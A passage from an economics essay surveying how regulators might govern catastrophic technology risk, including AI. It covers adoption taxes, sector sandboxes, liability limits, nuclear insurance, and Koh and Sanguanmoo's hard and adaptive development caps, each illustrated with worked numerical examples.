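per year of use before any disaster. As in the planner's condition, μλη is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The rest of the formula is the present value of the damage that would fall on other people. A dangerous sector whose firms bear all the damage themselves pays nothing.

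In the earlier example of a sector where damage would be three times output, the old technology's output is 100 and growth is 2.6 percent. In year 30 the new technology would produce 20 more. With γ at the square root of 3, the firm expects to lose 15, so without a tax it would adopt, although society expects to lose 29. The correct tax is 14, which brings the firm's expected loss plus tax to 29, so it waits. By year 40 the tax has fallen to 9. The gain is now 27 and the firm's expected loss plus tax is 19, so it adopts when it should.

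The tax fell because people became more optimistic faster than the potential damage grew. The tax grows at rate g_N − λ(1 − μ). As μ approaches zero, this rate approaches g_N − λ, so the tax eventually declines towards zero only if λ is greater than g_N (Proposition 7). In the example λ is 5 percent, which is greater than g_N. If the average wait for a disaster were 40 years instead of 20, λ would be 2.5 percent and the tax would rise forever. Firms would still adopt eventually, because the tax would shrink as a share of what the new technology produces.

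The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. At 3.8 percent growth, the year-30 tax in the same sector is 144 instead of 14, which exceeds the sector's entire output with the old technology. The tax is also proportional to μ, so regulators who disagree about the chance of disaster would set very different taxes.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that firms keep all the extra output as profit. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) stress that markets usually give too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strict AI regulation makes this worse. If the firm in the example kept only 70 percent of the extra output, its gain in year 30 would be slightly less than its own expected loss, and it would wait even without a tax. A regulator who corrects for the harm to outsiders should therefore also count the benefits to them, though these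 are unlikely to be as large as the harm in a catastrophe.

### One tax for every sector

Setting a separate tax for every sector requires a lot of information. A single tax works just as well if the sectors where society would lose most are also the ones where firms would lose most (Proposition 8). At any date, the regulator sets the tax at the right level for the sector that is about to become safe enough to adopt the technology. Safer sectors pay too much but adopt anyway, while more dangerous sectors would pay too little, but their own potential losses still deter them.

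A uniform tax fails for social media and hospitals because it raises the cost of adoption equally for both, so the firm with less to lose still adopts first. A tax high enough to stop social media from adopting until year 43 would stop hospitals for at least as long. If the two sectors are the same size, the regulator's best option is to stop both from adopting until about year 38 and then allow both, which is nine years late for hospitals and five years early for social media.

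Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a regulatory sandbox defined by sector. Sectors below some level of social damage may choose freely when to adopt, and the regulator bars the others from adopting until a set date. If she bars social media until year 43, hospitals adopt in year 28, and both dates are almost exactly right. A small temporary tax on hospitals would correct the remaining one-year error.

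Proposition 9 shows that some sandbox of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, provided γ is below δ in every sector. The proof uses a ban that lasts slightly longer than the barred firms would have waited anyway. They would have adopted too early, so a short extra delay must help. A long enough ban is worse than none, however, because the lost output outweighs the benefit of the delay. The regulator must also know which sectors are the most dangerous, although she doesn't need to put a price on the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a sandbox does at least as well as any uniform tax when firms adopt in exactly the wrong order.

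### When the defendant can't pay

Liability seems to avoid the problem of estimating damage in advance. A court measures the harm after it happens and makes whoever caused it pay. If the firm expects this, γ rises to δ and the firm makes the right choice on its own.

But a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with assets of $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though society would gain twenty times as much. It would make the same choice if the accident cost $20 billion or $20 trillion.

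A firm's limited ability to pay matters more when the tail is heavier. Suppose losses follow a power law and a firm can pay for accidents up to 100 times the smallest loss. If the tail exponent is 2, only 0.5 percent of the expected harm goes unpaid. If the exponent is 1.2, which means a heavier tail, a third of the expected harm goes unpaid, even though the firm pays in full for all but about 1 accident in 250. Because the accidents it can't fully pay for are so rare, someone reviewing past court cases would probably conclude that liability was working well.

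A tax on use doesn't have this problem because the firm pays it before anything goes wrong. Taxes charged after a disaster are less reliable, and Acemoglu and Lensman set them aside partly because firms may not believe the government will charge them. After a disaster, every firm that can switch back has already done so, and taxing the ones that are stuck wouldn't change what they do, so a government might well spare them.

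### The American nuclear liability law

With the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress tried to make liability work for very large accidents. It capped private companies' liability to encourage them to build reactors. In return, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium in 2025 of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5 percent surcharge, these two layers make up the $16 billion pool mentioned earlier.

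No American accident has come close to drawing on the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts the damage to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion. It calculates that liability for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. The law also limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so owners would take almost seven years to pay their full share.

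Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Supporters reply that it guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might deliver late or not at all. Both are partly right. A utility worth $5 billion couldn't pay $90 billion even if the law allowed victims to claim it, so the cap reduces their compensation by less than it appears to, and they probably get more from the shared pool than they could from the utility alone.

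The pool does much less to make the individual owner careful. After a serious accident, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same assessment as every other reactor owner, about 1 percent of the second layer. The owner also loses the plant, and it has reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants because it would help pay for their accidents. But neither makes its costs rise with the harm it does to its neighbours.

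We can also infer little about the tail from the premium. If insurers charge $1.1 million to cover $500 million and expect premiums to at least cover payouts, they must think the yearly chance of a full payout is below about 1 in 450. Their price would be the same whether the worst accident cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. The law sets the first layer at the most that private insurers will sell, so there is no market price for anything larger.

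### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes extending liability to the risk of catastrophes so large that nobody could collect damages afterward. When a system causes a smaller harm that it could have caused on a much larger scale, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance.

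Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident with the same cause. Ordinary liability for the smaller accident costs the developer an expected $10 million a year. To make the developer also pay for the catastrophe's expected harm of $1 billion a year, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident.

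This would give developers a strong reason to fix the shared cause. But the award is a hundred times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the damage would be constitutional, so a legislature might have to create the charge. The developer would also need $10.1 billion to pay it, which is one reason to make insurance compulsory. The nuclear case suggests, however, that private insurers may not offer that much.

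The proposal also requires a court to estimate how likely the catastrophe was to calculate the $10 billion, and liability was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a laboratory's only leak starts a pandemic, there is no earlier near miss to charge for.

### Gans's case for acting afterwards

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more optimistic about liability. He models two competing versions of a new technology, A and B, either of which may be harmful. People learn whether a version is harmful only by using it, and scientists choose which version to improve. Once A has proved harmful, a regulator can ban research on it, ban its use, tax its use or make firms liable for the harm. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use, and that a ban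 on research does worst.

Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a version's value to its user, and a harmful version does 15 of damage to other people. After one success, A is worth −5 to society, but after two it is worth 5. If the regulator bans research on A, firms can go on using the existing version at a loss to society. If she bans its use instead, that loss stops, but scientists have no reason to improve A until it is worth having. A tax of 15 also stops firms from using the current version, but lets scientists profit from a better one.

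Liability improves on the tax because it also covers version B, whose harm is still uncertain. Suppose B has had one success and has a 1-in-3 chance of being harmful. It earns a firm 10, but its expected harm is 5, so it is worth 5 to society, the same as a twice-improved A. In Gans's model the regulator can tax only harm that is already known, so firms compare 5 from A with 10 from B and use too much of B. A firm that would have to pay for B's harm subtracts the expected 5 and values B at 5, the same as A. If the firm can pay no more than the 10 it earns from B, it expects to pay 3.3 and values B at 6.7, which is still closer to B's social value than 10 is.

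The same example shows why this ranking doesn't extend to extreme harms. If a harmful version did 1,500 of damage instead of 15, the expected harm of B would be 500, but the firm would still expect to pay only 3.3 and would still use it. Gans says that bans become more attractive when the harm exceeds the benefit of even the most advanced version. Firms in his main model can also drop a harmful technology freely in the next period. His result is therefore a good argument against banning technologies whose harms are moderate and repairable, but it has little bearing on tail risks.

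### Prices or quantities

When a regulator does act in advance, she can set a price and let firms choose how much to do, or set a limit and let the cost fall where it may. If she knew everything, the two would give the same result. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a paper much older than his dismal theorem, asked which is better when she doesn't know how much firms gain from the activity. The average advantage of a tax over a fixed limit is

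σ²(b − c)/(2b²)

Here σ² measures her uncertainty about firms' gains, b is how steeply the gain from one more unit of activity falls as activity increases, and c is how steeply the harm from one more unit rises. The tax is better than the limit if b is larger than c, and worse if b is smaller.

For example, suppose the regulator expects the best level of activity to be 50. Firms' gain from one more unit falls by 1 with each unit (b = 1), and this gain may be 20 higher or lower than she expects.

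| Slope of harm, c | Best level if gains are low or high | Level under a tax | Level under a limit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34 or 66 | 30 or 70 | 50 | Tax, by 150 |
| 4 | 46 or 54 | 30 or 70 | 50 | Limit, by 600 |

Under a tax, firms expand to 70 units when their gains are high. This does little damage if each extra unit is about as harmful as the last, but a lot if each is much more harmful than the one before.

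Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it makes the tax and the limit worse by the same amount. So uncertainty about a tail risk is not by itself a reason to prefer a limit. It becomes one if the technology tends to be more dangerous when it is more profitable, because firms under a tax would then expand most when the danger is greatest. For example, a more capable AI system can be more useful to both customers and criminals.

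Catastrophic harm doesn't have to rise steeply. If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent yearly chance of starting a pandemic, the tenth adds slightly less to the total risk than the first. Because each laboratory adds nearly the same risk, this case favours charging each one a fee, if the regulator can work out the right amount. Harm does rise steeply near a threshold, such as a level of capability beyond which engineers can no longer control a system.

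Even then, the regulator needs a rough idea of where the threshold is. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each step adds a 1 percent chance of crossing it, and the expected harm rises in a straight line. If she is fairly sure it lies between 60 and 70, steps below 60 are safe and each step from there to 70 adds about 10 percent. Weitzman's argument for a limit is much stronger in the second case. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for a hard cap for a different reason, which is that developers know things about the technology that the regulator doesn't.

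## The case for a fixed cap on development

In Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits, the regulator doesn't know how much firms gain from an activity. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the developer learns about a technology's dangers while working on it, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or what it may learn next.

The technology in the model is either safe or harmful, and its *level* measures how far its development has gone. For AI, the level might be the amount of computation used to train the largest models. A higher level brings larger gains if the technology is safe and larger losses if it is harmful, and nobody can go back to a lower one. The developer and the regulator start with the same belief about whether the technology is safe. The developer then learns more only by developing it further, which economists call *learning by doing*. The developer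 is also less cautious than society because it bears only part of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator decides in advance how much the developer must pay if it stops at each level of development. The payment can't depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, which rules out perfect liability. One reason for this restriction is that firms can pay only so much. Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that a court can punish a developer for a harmful technology only if someone has developed it far enough to reveal the harm, and the regulator wants to stop development before that point.

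### The worst-case guarantee

To compare policies by expected value, the regulator would need a probability for every way the developer might learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead rank policies by their *worst-case guarantee*, which is a policy's payoff under the least favourable learning pattern they consider.

This approach is much narrower than the maximin rule that Phillips-Robins criticised. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful and averages over good and bad outcomes. She assumes the worst only about how the developer learns. A new heart drug with a 0.001 percent chance of serious harm could therefore pass easily.

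Theorem 1 in the paper's 2024 version describes a policy with the best possible guarantee. The developer pays a fee to begin and nothing more for further development, but may not exceed a hard cap.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are constructed and don't come from the paper. Everyone starts out 80 percent sure that a technology is safe. If it is safe, developing it to level l gains l for society and l for the developer. If it is harmful, society loses l² and the developer loses only l²/4. With no further news, society expects

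0.8l − 0.2l²

which is highest at level 2. The developer expects 0.8l − 0.05l², which is highest at level 8.

Suppose the regulator values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of any other benefit to society. She can collect the developer's expected profit as a fee, so she sets the cap where the sum of the developer's and society's payoffs from the technology is highest. The sum is 1.6l − 0.25l², which peaks at level 3.2. The developer expects to gain 2.048 at that level, and this becomes the fee. Society gets 0.512 from the technology and 2.048 from the fee, a total of 2.56.

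No policy can guarantee society more than 2.56. The proof starts with a developer that learns nothing, so its belief stays at 80 percent. It won't take part if it expects to lose money, so the regulator can collect at most its whole expected gain. Society therefore can't get more than the highest value of the sum, which is 2.56. Since the developer might learn nothing, this limit applies to every policy's guarantee.

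In the model, the developer will always pay the fee. If it learns nothing, it develops up to the cap and breaks even, and the model assumes that it takes part when indifferent. If it learns something, it can still ignore that information and develop up to the cap, so it expects to do at least as well.

Learning can't make society worse off under this policy. A developer that goes to the cap reaches the same level as it would have without learning, and one that stops earlier must have become pessimistic. For example, a developer that stops at level 1 must believe the chance that the technology is safe is at most one third. At that belief, society would have preferred to stop at level 0.25, so stopping at 1 is better for society than going on to 3.2. Every voluntary early stop therefore suits the regulator, even though she can't see the developer's reasons for it. Society's expected payoff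 is at least 2.56 and may be much higher. If the developer learns at level 1 whether the technology is safe, it abandons a harmful technology there, and the expected payoff is about 4.4.

The cap is higher than the level that is best for society only because the regulator values revenue. As the regulator gives revenue less weight, the cap falls towards 2.

| Value of $1 of revenue | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|
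| $1.00 | 3.2 | 2.05 |
| $0.50 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| $0.10 | 2.15 | 1.49 |
| $0 | 2 | none needed |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2025 rewrite uses the last row as its main case. The government could hand any revenue back, so the regulator charges no fee and sets the cap at the level she would choose herself. They call this a regulatory sandbox. It limits the level of development, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox separates sectors.

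### Why not tax each step?

The regulator could also charge the developer for each level it reaches. In the example, a charge of 0.6 per level would make the developer stop at 2, the level society wants, but only if the developer holds the original belief.

| Developer's belief that the technology is safe | Society's best level | Developer's choice, untaxed | Developer's choice, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
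| 70% | 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 18 | 6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 38 | 14 |

A taxed developer stops too early after bad news and goes too far after good news. Under a cap, the developer pays no charge below the limit, so if it stops before reaching the cap, development has always passed the level that is best for society. When a taxed developer stops, the regulator can't tell whether the danger or the tax was the reason.

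Limited liability fails in another way. Suppose the developer must compensate outsiders but can pay no more than 3, enough to cover all their losses at level 2. Above level 2 its bill stops growing, so under the original belief it still goes to level 8.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, takes up Weitzman's question in a different setting and also finds that a ceiling on a harmful activity is the policy that does best in the worst case. Kang adds that a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows whether the people with the highest demand do more or less harm than others.

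### Weak optimism

A hard cap also stops developers with good reasons to continue. At level 3.2, the developer in the example wants to continue if it is more than 62 percent sure that the technology is safe, while society would want it to continue only if it is more than 86 percent sure. A developer whose belief falls between these figures is weakly optimistic. The regulator can't find out how sure a developer is by asking, because one that is 70 percent sure would claim to be 95 percent sure if this raised the cap.

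Theorem 2 (Theorem 4 in the 2025 rewrite) describes the worst that can happen without a cap. In the worst learning pattern, the only news the developer can receive at each level is that the technology is harmful, and the developer then stops. If no such news arrives, the developer's confidence rises just enough to make the next step worthwhile.

In the example, this pattern has no news at all up to level 8. To go further, the developer needs odds of at least l/2 to 1 that the technology is safe. By Bayes's rule, the odds rise from the original 4 to 1 to l/2 to 1 if a fraction 8/l of harmful technologies remain undetected at level l. At level 16, half of the harmful ones have revealed themselves, and at level 80, nine tenths have. The few that remain undetected do enormous damage, because the harm grows with the square of the level. If the highest possible level is L, society's expected payoff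 is

12.8 − 2.4L

At L = 100, society's expected loss is about 227. If the developer had learned nothing, it would have stopped at 8 and society's expected loss would have been 6.4. The developer expects to gain 3.2 in both cases, so the information has no value to the developer but makes society's expected loss about 35 times larger.

This pattern looks contrived because the bad news has to arrive at exactly the right rate, but patterns close to it are also harmful. If only half as many harmful technologies remained undetected at each level beyond 8, society's expected loss would still be 80.

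Koh and Sanguanmoo connect weak optimism with extreme tail risks. A technology whose main danger is a pandemic, for example, may give no sign of trouble until the pandemic starts, and each quiet stage makes the developer a little more confident. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that gradual release makes AI safe because developers learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo respond that learning alone does not guarantee safety, because a developer may learn just enough to continue when society would want it to stop.

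They also note that many AI scientists warn of serious dangers but continue their work, and suggest that this is consistent with weak optimism. It is, but it isn't strong evidence for weak optimism. Some of those scientists may continue, whatever they have learned about the technology's safety, because they expect a less careful rival to build it if they don't.

### When risk aversion makes the loss unbounded

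The example above assumes that the developer ignores three quarters of the harm. Weak optimism can also lead to large losses when the developer and society face the same outcomes and differ only in how much they dislike risk. In an example from the 2024 version, a safe technology adds l to wealth and a harmful one subtracts l. Both sides have *constant absolute risk aversion*, so wealth W has utility −e^(−γW), where a larger γ means greater caution. The developer's value is γ_A and society's is γ_P.

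If μ is the developer's belief that the technology is safe, one more unit of development gains it μγ_A·e^(−γ_A·l) in expected utility and costs it (1 − μ)γ_A·e^(γ_A·l). These are equal when

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(2γ_A·l)

The odds of safety that the developer requires therefore grow exponentially with the level. Under weak optimism its actual odds just keep pace, so the chance that a harmful technology is still undetected shrinks in proportion to e^(−2γ_A·l). Society's loss from that technology grows as e^(γ_P·l). The product of the two grows with the level if

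γ_P > 2γ_A

The figures below assume even odds at the start and γ_A = 0.5. The last two columns show society's loss at each level multiplied by the chance that a harmful technology is still undetected there.

| Level | Chance that a harmful technology is still undetected | Chance × loss, γ_P = 0.8 | Chance × loss, γ_P = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.14 | 148 |
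| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.02 | 22,000 |

At γ_P = 1.5, the regulator has more to fear at level 20 than at level 5, even though a harmful technology is over three million times less likely to reach level 20 undetected than to reach level 5 undetected.

The 2024 version states the condition in two ways. The first, 2γ_P > γ_A, is true of any society at least as cautious as the developer. It must be a slip, since the explanation that follows and the calculation in Appendix B both support γ_P > 2γ_A.

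The 2025 rewrite gives a similar example using η, the measure of risk aversion in Jones's models. Consumption grows exponentially with the level if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. If society's η is 2, its worst-case loss is bounded when the developer's η is 1.6 but unbounded when it is 1.4. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that even small differences in caution can be disastrous.

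That conclusion holds only if the technology has no highest level and wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus rejected the second assumption in Weitzman's model. If either condition fails, the value of a cap depends on how bad the worst possible loss is.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

The regulator learns nothing in Theorem 1. In Theorem 3 she can learn too, though never more than the developer. The best guarantee then comes from an *adaptive cap*, which she sets at the point where she would stop based on her own information alone.

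In the constructed example, with no weight on revenue, suppose a public safety test becomes possible at level 1. A harmful technology fails it 80 percent of the time and a safe one 30 percent of the time. If the technology passes, the regulator becomes 93 percent sure it is safe and raises the cap from 2 to 7. If it fails, she becomes only 60 percent sure. Her best level would then be 0.75, which the developer has already exceeded, so she orders an immediate stop. A developer that knew only the test result would have continued to level 3. The test raises society's expected payoff under the cap from 0.8 to about 2.0, although the regulator will stop 30 percent of safe technologies at level 1.

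The regulator may also raise the cap to learn from a test. If the test is possible only at level 3, it is worth letting the developer pass level 2 to run it, but if the test is possible only at level 4, the extra danger outweighs the information.

Drug trials work in much this way. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company test a new drug on more people in each phase, and after each phase it can halt the trial. The company can also stop by itself if the results look bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo call drugs "transparently learnable" because randomised trials tell the regulator almost as much as the company knows. They think advanced AI is often opaque, since nobody can say what the next model will teach us about the safety of later ones. The cap would then adapt very little unless the regulator paid for research of her own. (Time plays no part in this model. In a later paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo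 let people learn by waiting as well, which leads to speed limits.)

Other policies can match the adaptive cap's guarantee, including one that rewards the developer for reaching the cap. But such a reward gives the developer a reason to ignore bad news. Suppose the cap is 2 and the developer receives a subsidy of 1 for reaching it. If it discovers at level 1 that the technology is harmful, it loses 0.25 by stopping and nothing by continuing, so it continues and society loses 4 instead of 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review by Allen (2025), who found that some financial regulators began promoting the firms in their regulatory sandboxes.

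The regulator also has no reason to abandon an adaptive cap later. If the developer stops early, she can infer that development has already passed the level she prefers, so she won't offer better terms to continue. If the developer reaches the cap and asks for more, she still can't rule out that it is only weakly optimistic.

### What the cap gives up

The loss from the cap is easiest to see when the developer has learned that the technology is almost certainly safe. Suppose the developer reaches a cap of 2 and is 99 percent sure the technology is safe. If society knew what the developer knows, it would choose a level of 49.5 and expect to gain about 24.5, compared with 1.9 under the cap.

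A regulator who cared about expected value might therefore reject the cap. In a simple example, the highest level is 100, and the developer either discovers the truth at level 1 or follows the weakly optimistic pattern described above. Without a cap, society expects to gain about 80 in the first case and lose about 227 in the second. With a cap at 2, it expects to gain 1.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If these were the regulator's only options, the cap would be better only if the chance of weak optimism were more than about 1 in 4. She may have no basis for estimating that chance, but she doesn't need a precise figure to judge whether it is above or below a quarter.

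The comparison is very different under constant absolute risk aversion. The possible gain in utility is bounded, but the expected loss from weak optimism is unbounded, provided that γ_P is more than 2γ_A. Any positive chance of weak optimism then justifies some cap if the technology can be developed far enough. The case for assuming the worst is therefore strong when the losses could far exceed all the possible gains, and much weaker when the gains could be comparable.

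Koh and Sanguanmoo say that worst-case reasoning is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it here by arguing that a regulator gives up little by using it. If she learns quickly, the adaptive cap soon reflects what she knows. If she learns slowly, their Proposition 2 shows that even an expected-value regulator with sufficiently spread-out beliefs would impose a hard limit at some finite level. This second argument is incomplete because the expected-value regulator's limit could be far above the worst-case cap, so the proposition supports having a limit but doesn't show that a regulator gives up little by setting a low one.

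### Where to put the cap

The cap protects a regulator who doesn't know what the developer may learn, but not one whose initial estimate of the risk is wrong. In the example, the cap is 2 if she initially puts the chance that the technology is harmful at 20 percent, and about 250 if she puts it at 0.2 percent. Experts' estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by the same factor of 100. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that they recommend a type of rule, not a particular limit, and acknowledge that real regulators may set limits too strictly or too loosely.

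The cap with an entry fee also requires the regulator to know the developer's preferences. If the developer in the example stood to lose l²/2 from a harmful technology instead of l²/4, it would expect to gain only 1.5 at the cap, so it would refuse to pay the 2.05 fee and society would get nothing. If the regulator knows only the range of possible preferences, she can still find the fee and cap with the best guarantee by planning for the least favourable preferences in that range. In the 2025 version, which has no fee, she needs to know only that the developer is no more cautious than society.

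Even that assumption can fail if innovators capture too little of the benefit they create, as Bryan and Teodoridis worry. In the example, a developer that bore a quarter of the harm but kept only a tenth of the gain would stop at level 0.8, well before society's best level of 2. A cap can't correct this, and the argument that early stops suit the regulator fails. The assumption is more plausible for a technology whose worst outcome would bankrupt the developer many times over, because the developer would then bear only a tiny share of the harm.

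### Several developers and enforcement

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat a race between companies as a single company with a greater appetite for risk. This accounts for the pressure to hurry but not for companies learning different things. Suppose a harmful technology gives a warning at level 1, and each company has a 90 percent chance of noticing it. A single company would stop nine times out of ten. If there are five and they notice independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one misses the warning and continues. The cap still limits how far they can go if it applies to all of them, but society can rely much less on voluntary early stops.

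The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the level of development and make passing the cap prohibitively expensive. A developer that is certain the technology is safe would gain 98 by going from level 2 to level 100, so the fine would have to exceed 98 even if the regulator caught every violation. If the regulator caught only 1 in 10, the fine would have to exceed 980. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a real cap probably needs inspections and the power to shut down equipment before the company passes the limit. The two economists leave political feasibility and international coordination for later work. A country's cap does not limit foreign developers that the country can't monitor or restrain.

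## Learning from use, learning from time, and speed limits

In the model behind the hard cap, developers learn about a technology only by developing it further. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. People learn about most technologies in both ways.

| Technology | Learning by doing | Learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A drug | A side effect that strikes 1 patient in 50,000 shows up once hundreds of thousands take the drug | Some of the first patients develop cancer ten years later |
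| A reactor design | The first full-size plant shows how the coolant behaves at full power | Decades of radiation make that plant's steel vessel brittle |
| An AI system | A larger model turns out to have abilities that smaller ones lacked | Hackers gradually find ways around an existing model's safeguards |

The examples in the last column still require somebody to use the technology. A drug's delayed cancers, for instance, can appear only in patients who have taken it. The best policy may therefore be to start small and then wait, which neither model can fully represent.

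### When harms appear only in use

Gans changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. In each of two periods, full use brings a gain of b and, if the technology is harmful, damage of d, which is larger than b. Both the gain and the damage are proportional to use.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and the planner doesn't discount the future. If she couldn't learn anything, she should adopt the technology only if its chance of being harmful were below 25 percent. Now suppose that the chance is 30 percent, but she can learn from use and reverse her decision. Full use in the first period has an expected value of −0.2, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that it is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period. Otherwise she drops it. The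 expected total is 0.5, so she should adopt at once, even though she expects the first period to do more harm than good.

In general, she should adopt a reversible technology if

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

Here μ is the chance that the technology is harmful and δ is the weight she gives to the second period. With the numbers above and δ = 1, the cutoff is 40 percent. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own calculation leads to a plus.)

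If adoption is irreversible, early use still provides information, but sectors that adopt the technology can't stop using it if it turns out to be harmful. The next table shows the best level of use in the first period, calculated from the model's payoffs. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology, however many people use it.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
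|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious when adoption is irreversible, and it can make a pessimistic one bolder. At a 20 percent chance of harm, adopting in two thirds of the economy is worth 0.47, compared with 0.40 for full adoption and 0.20 for waiting. If the planner can learn from the laboratory, waiting is worth 0.50, the best choice. When adoption is reversible, laboratory learning doesn't affect first-period use, because the planner will get the news anyway and can act on it.

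So the argument for early, limited use depends on whether laboratory tests could reveal the harm. Gans thinks such tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when the effect depends on how people respond, as with chatbots in schools. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, also lists misinformation and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before deployment.

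Gans's paper is mainly about familiar harms like these. His result gives much less support to early use when there is a tail risk. If damage were 1,000 times the gain, the prospect of learning would raise the acceptable chance of harm from 0.1 percent to only 0.2 percent, because the planner still faces the risk in the first period. Like Acemoglu and Lensman's model, his leaves out catastrophes that a single user can cause. A small trial will probably miss a rare harm. If a drug injures 1 patient in 50,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 6 percent chance of including any injuries.

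### Testing before release

Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. In Gans's reversible case, a small experiment is never the best choice, because trying a technology in 1 percent of the economy gives only a 1 percent chance of finding the harm. By contrast, the main model in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes that a release to a tiny group of users, which they call *beta testing*, is as informative as a release to everyone.

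A developer first chooses how far to go beyond existing algorithms. The further it goes, the harder it is to predict the effects on other people, such as a more polarised electorate. The developer then decides whether to test the new algorithm or release it immediately, and can withdraw it after seeing the results.

The developer suffers from these effects only as much as any other member of the public. Suppose a million households would each pay $50 for an algorithm, and each user costs every household a hundredth of a cent. Each user does $100 of damage in total, but the developer bears only a hundredth of a cent of it and sells the product. The developer and society agree on immediate release when the expected damage is very small and on a test when it is very large. They disagree in between, so banning only the most dangerous algorithms wouldn't solve the problem.

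Testing can also justify more ambitious technology. In one of their numerical examples, the unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 and releases the algorithm at once. The planner chooses 10.7, even though the algorithm will have harmful effects nine times out of ten, because she can test and withdraw it. Her choice depends on the test revealing everything while doing almost no damage, so the same reasoning would be reckless for a technology whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

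Guerreiro and colleagues confirm that liability fails when developers can't pay for all the damage, and that a tax on expected damage avoids this problem. If developers are more optimistic than the regulator, the right tax has to correct for the difference, but the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax, and under a hard cap they would pretend to be optimistic to get a higher cap.

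Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their conclusions between versions. In 2023, they found that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. By September 2024, they preferred a regulator who decides whether an algorithm needs a test and then whether to approve it. They described this as a compromise, because developers could still aim for algorithms that were too risky. The 2025 version added *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) now claim that a similar two-stage policy, with a sandbox for experiments, achieves the social optimum. The 2024 result is a reason to examine that claim carefully, because good regulatory decisions about finished algorithms don't necessarily lead developers to build the right ones.

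She could try to do so by announcing that she will reject every algorithm except the socially best kind. But if a developer built a different one that was still beneficial, she would be tempted to approve it, since the development costs would already be sunk and rejecting it would only deprive people of its benefits. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent* because the person who made it will want to abandon it later. Developers can foresee this and ignore the announcement.

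### A grid of level and time

*Technology Speed Limits* combines learning by doing and learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo picture a grid with the technology's level on one axis and time on the other. Each period, a firm can stay at its current level or move up, but not down. Its gain or loss in each period depends on its level and on whether the technology is safe.

People know more at higher levels and at later dates. The model doesn't specify whether someone knows more after one year at level 3 or three years at level 1. Some facts may take both scale and time to discover, such as a delayed side effect that occurs only at high doses.

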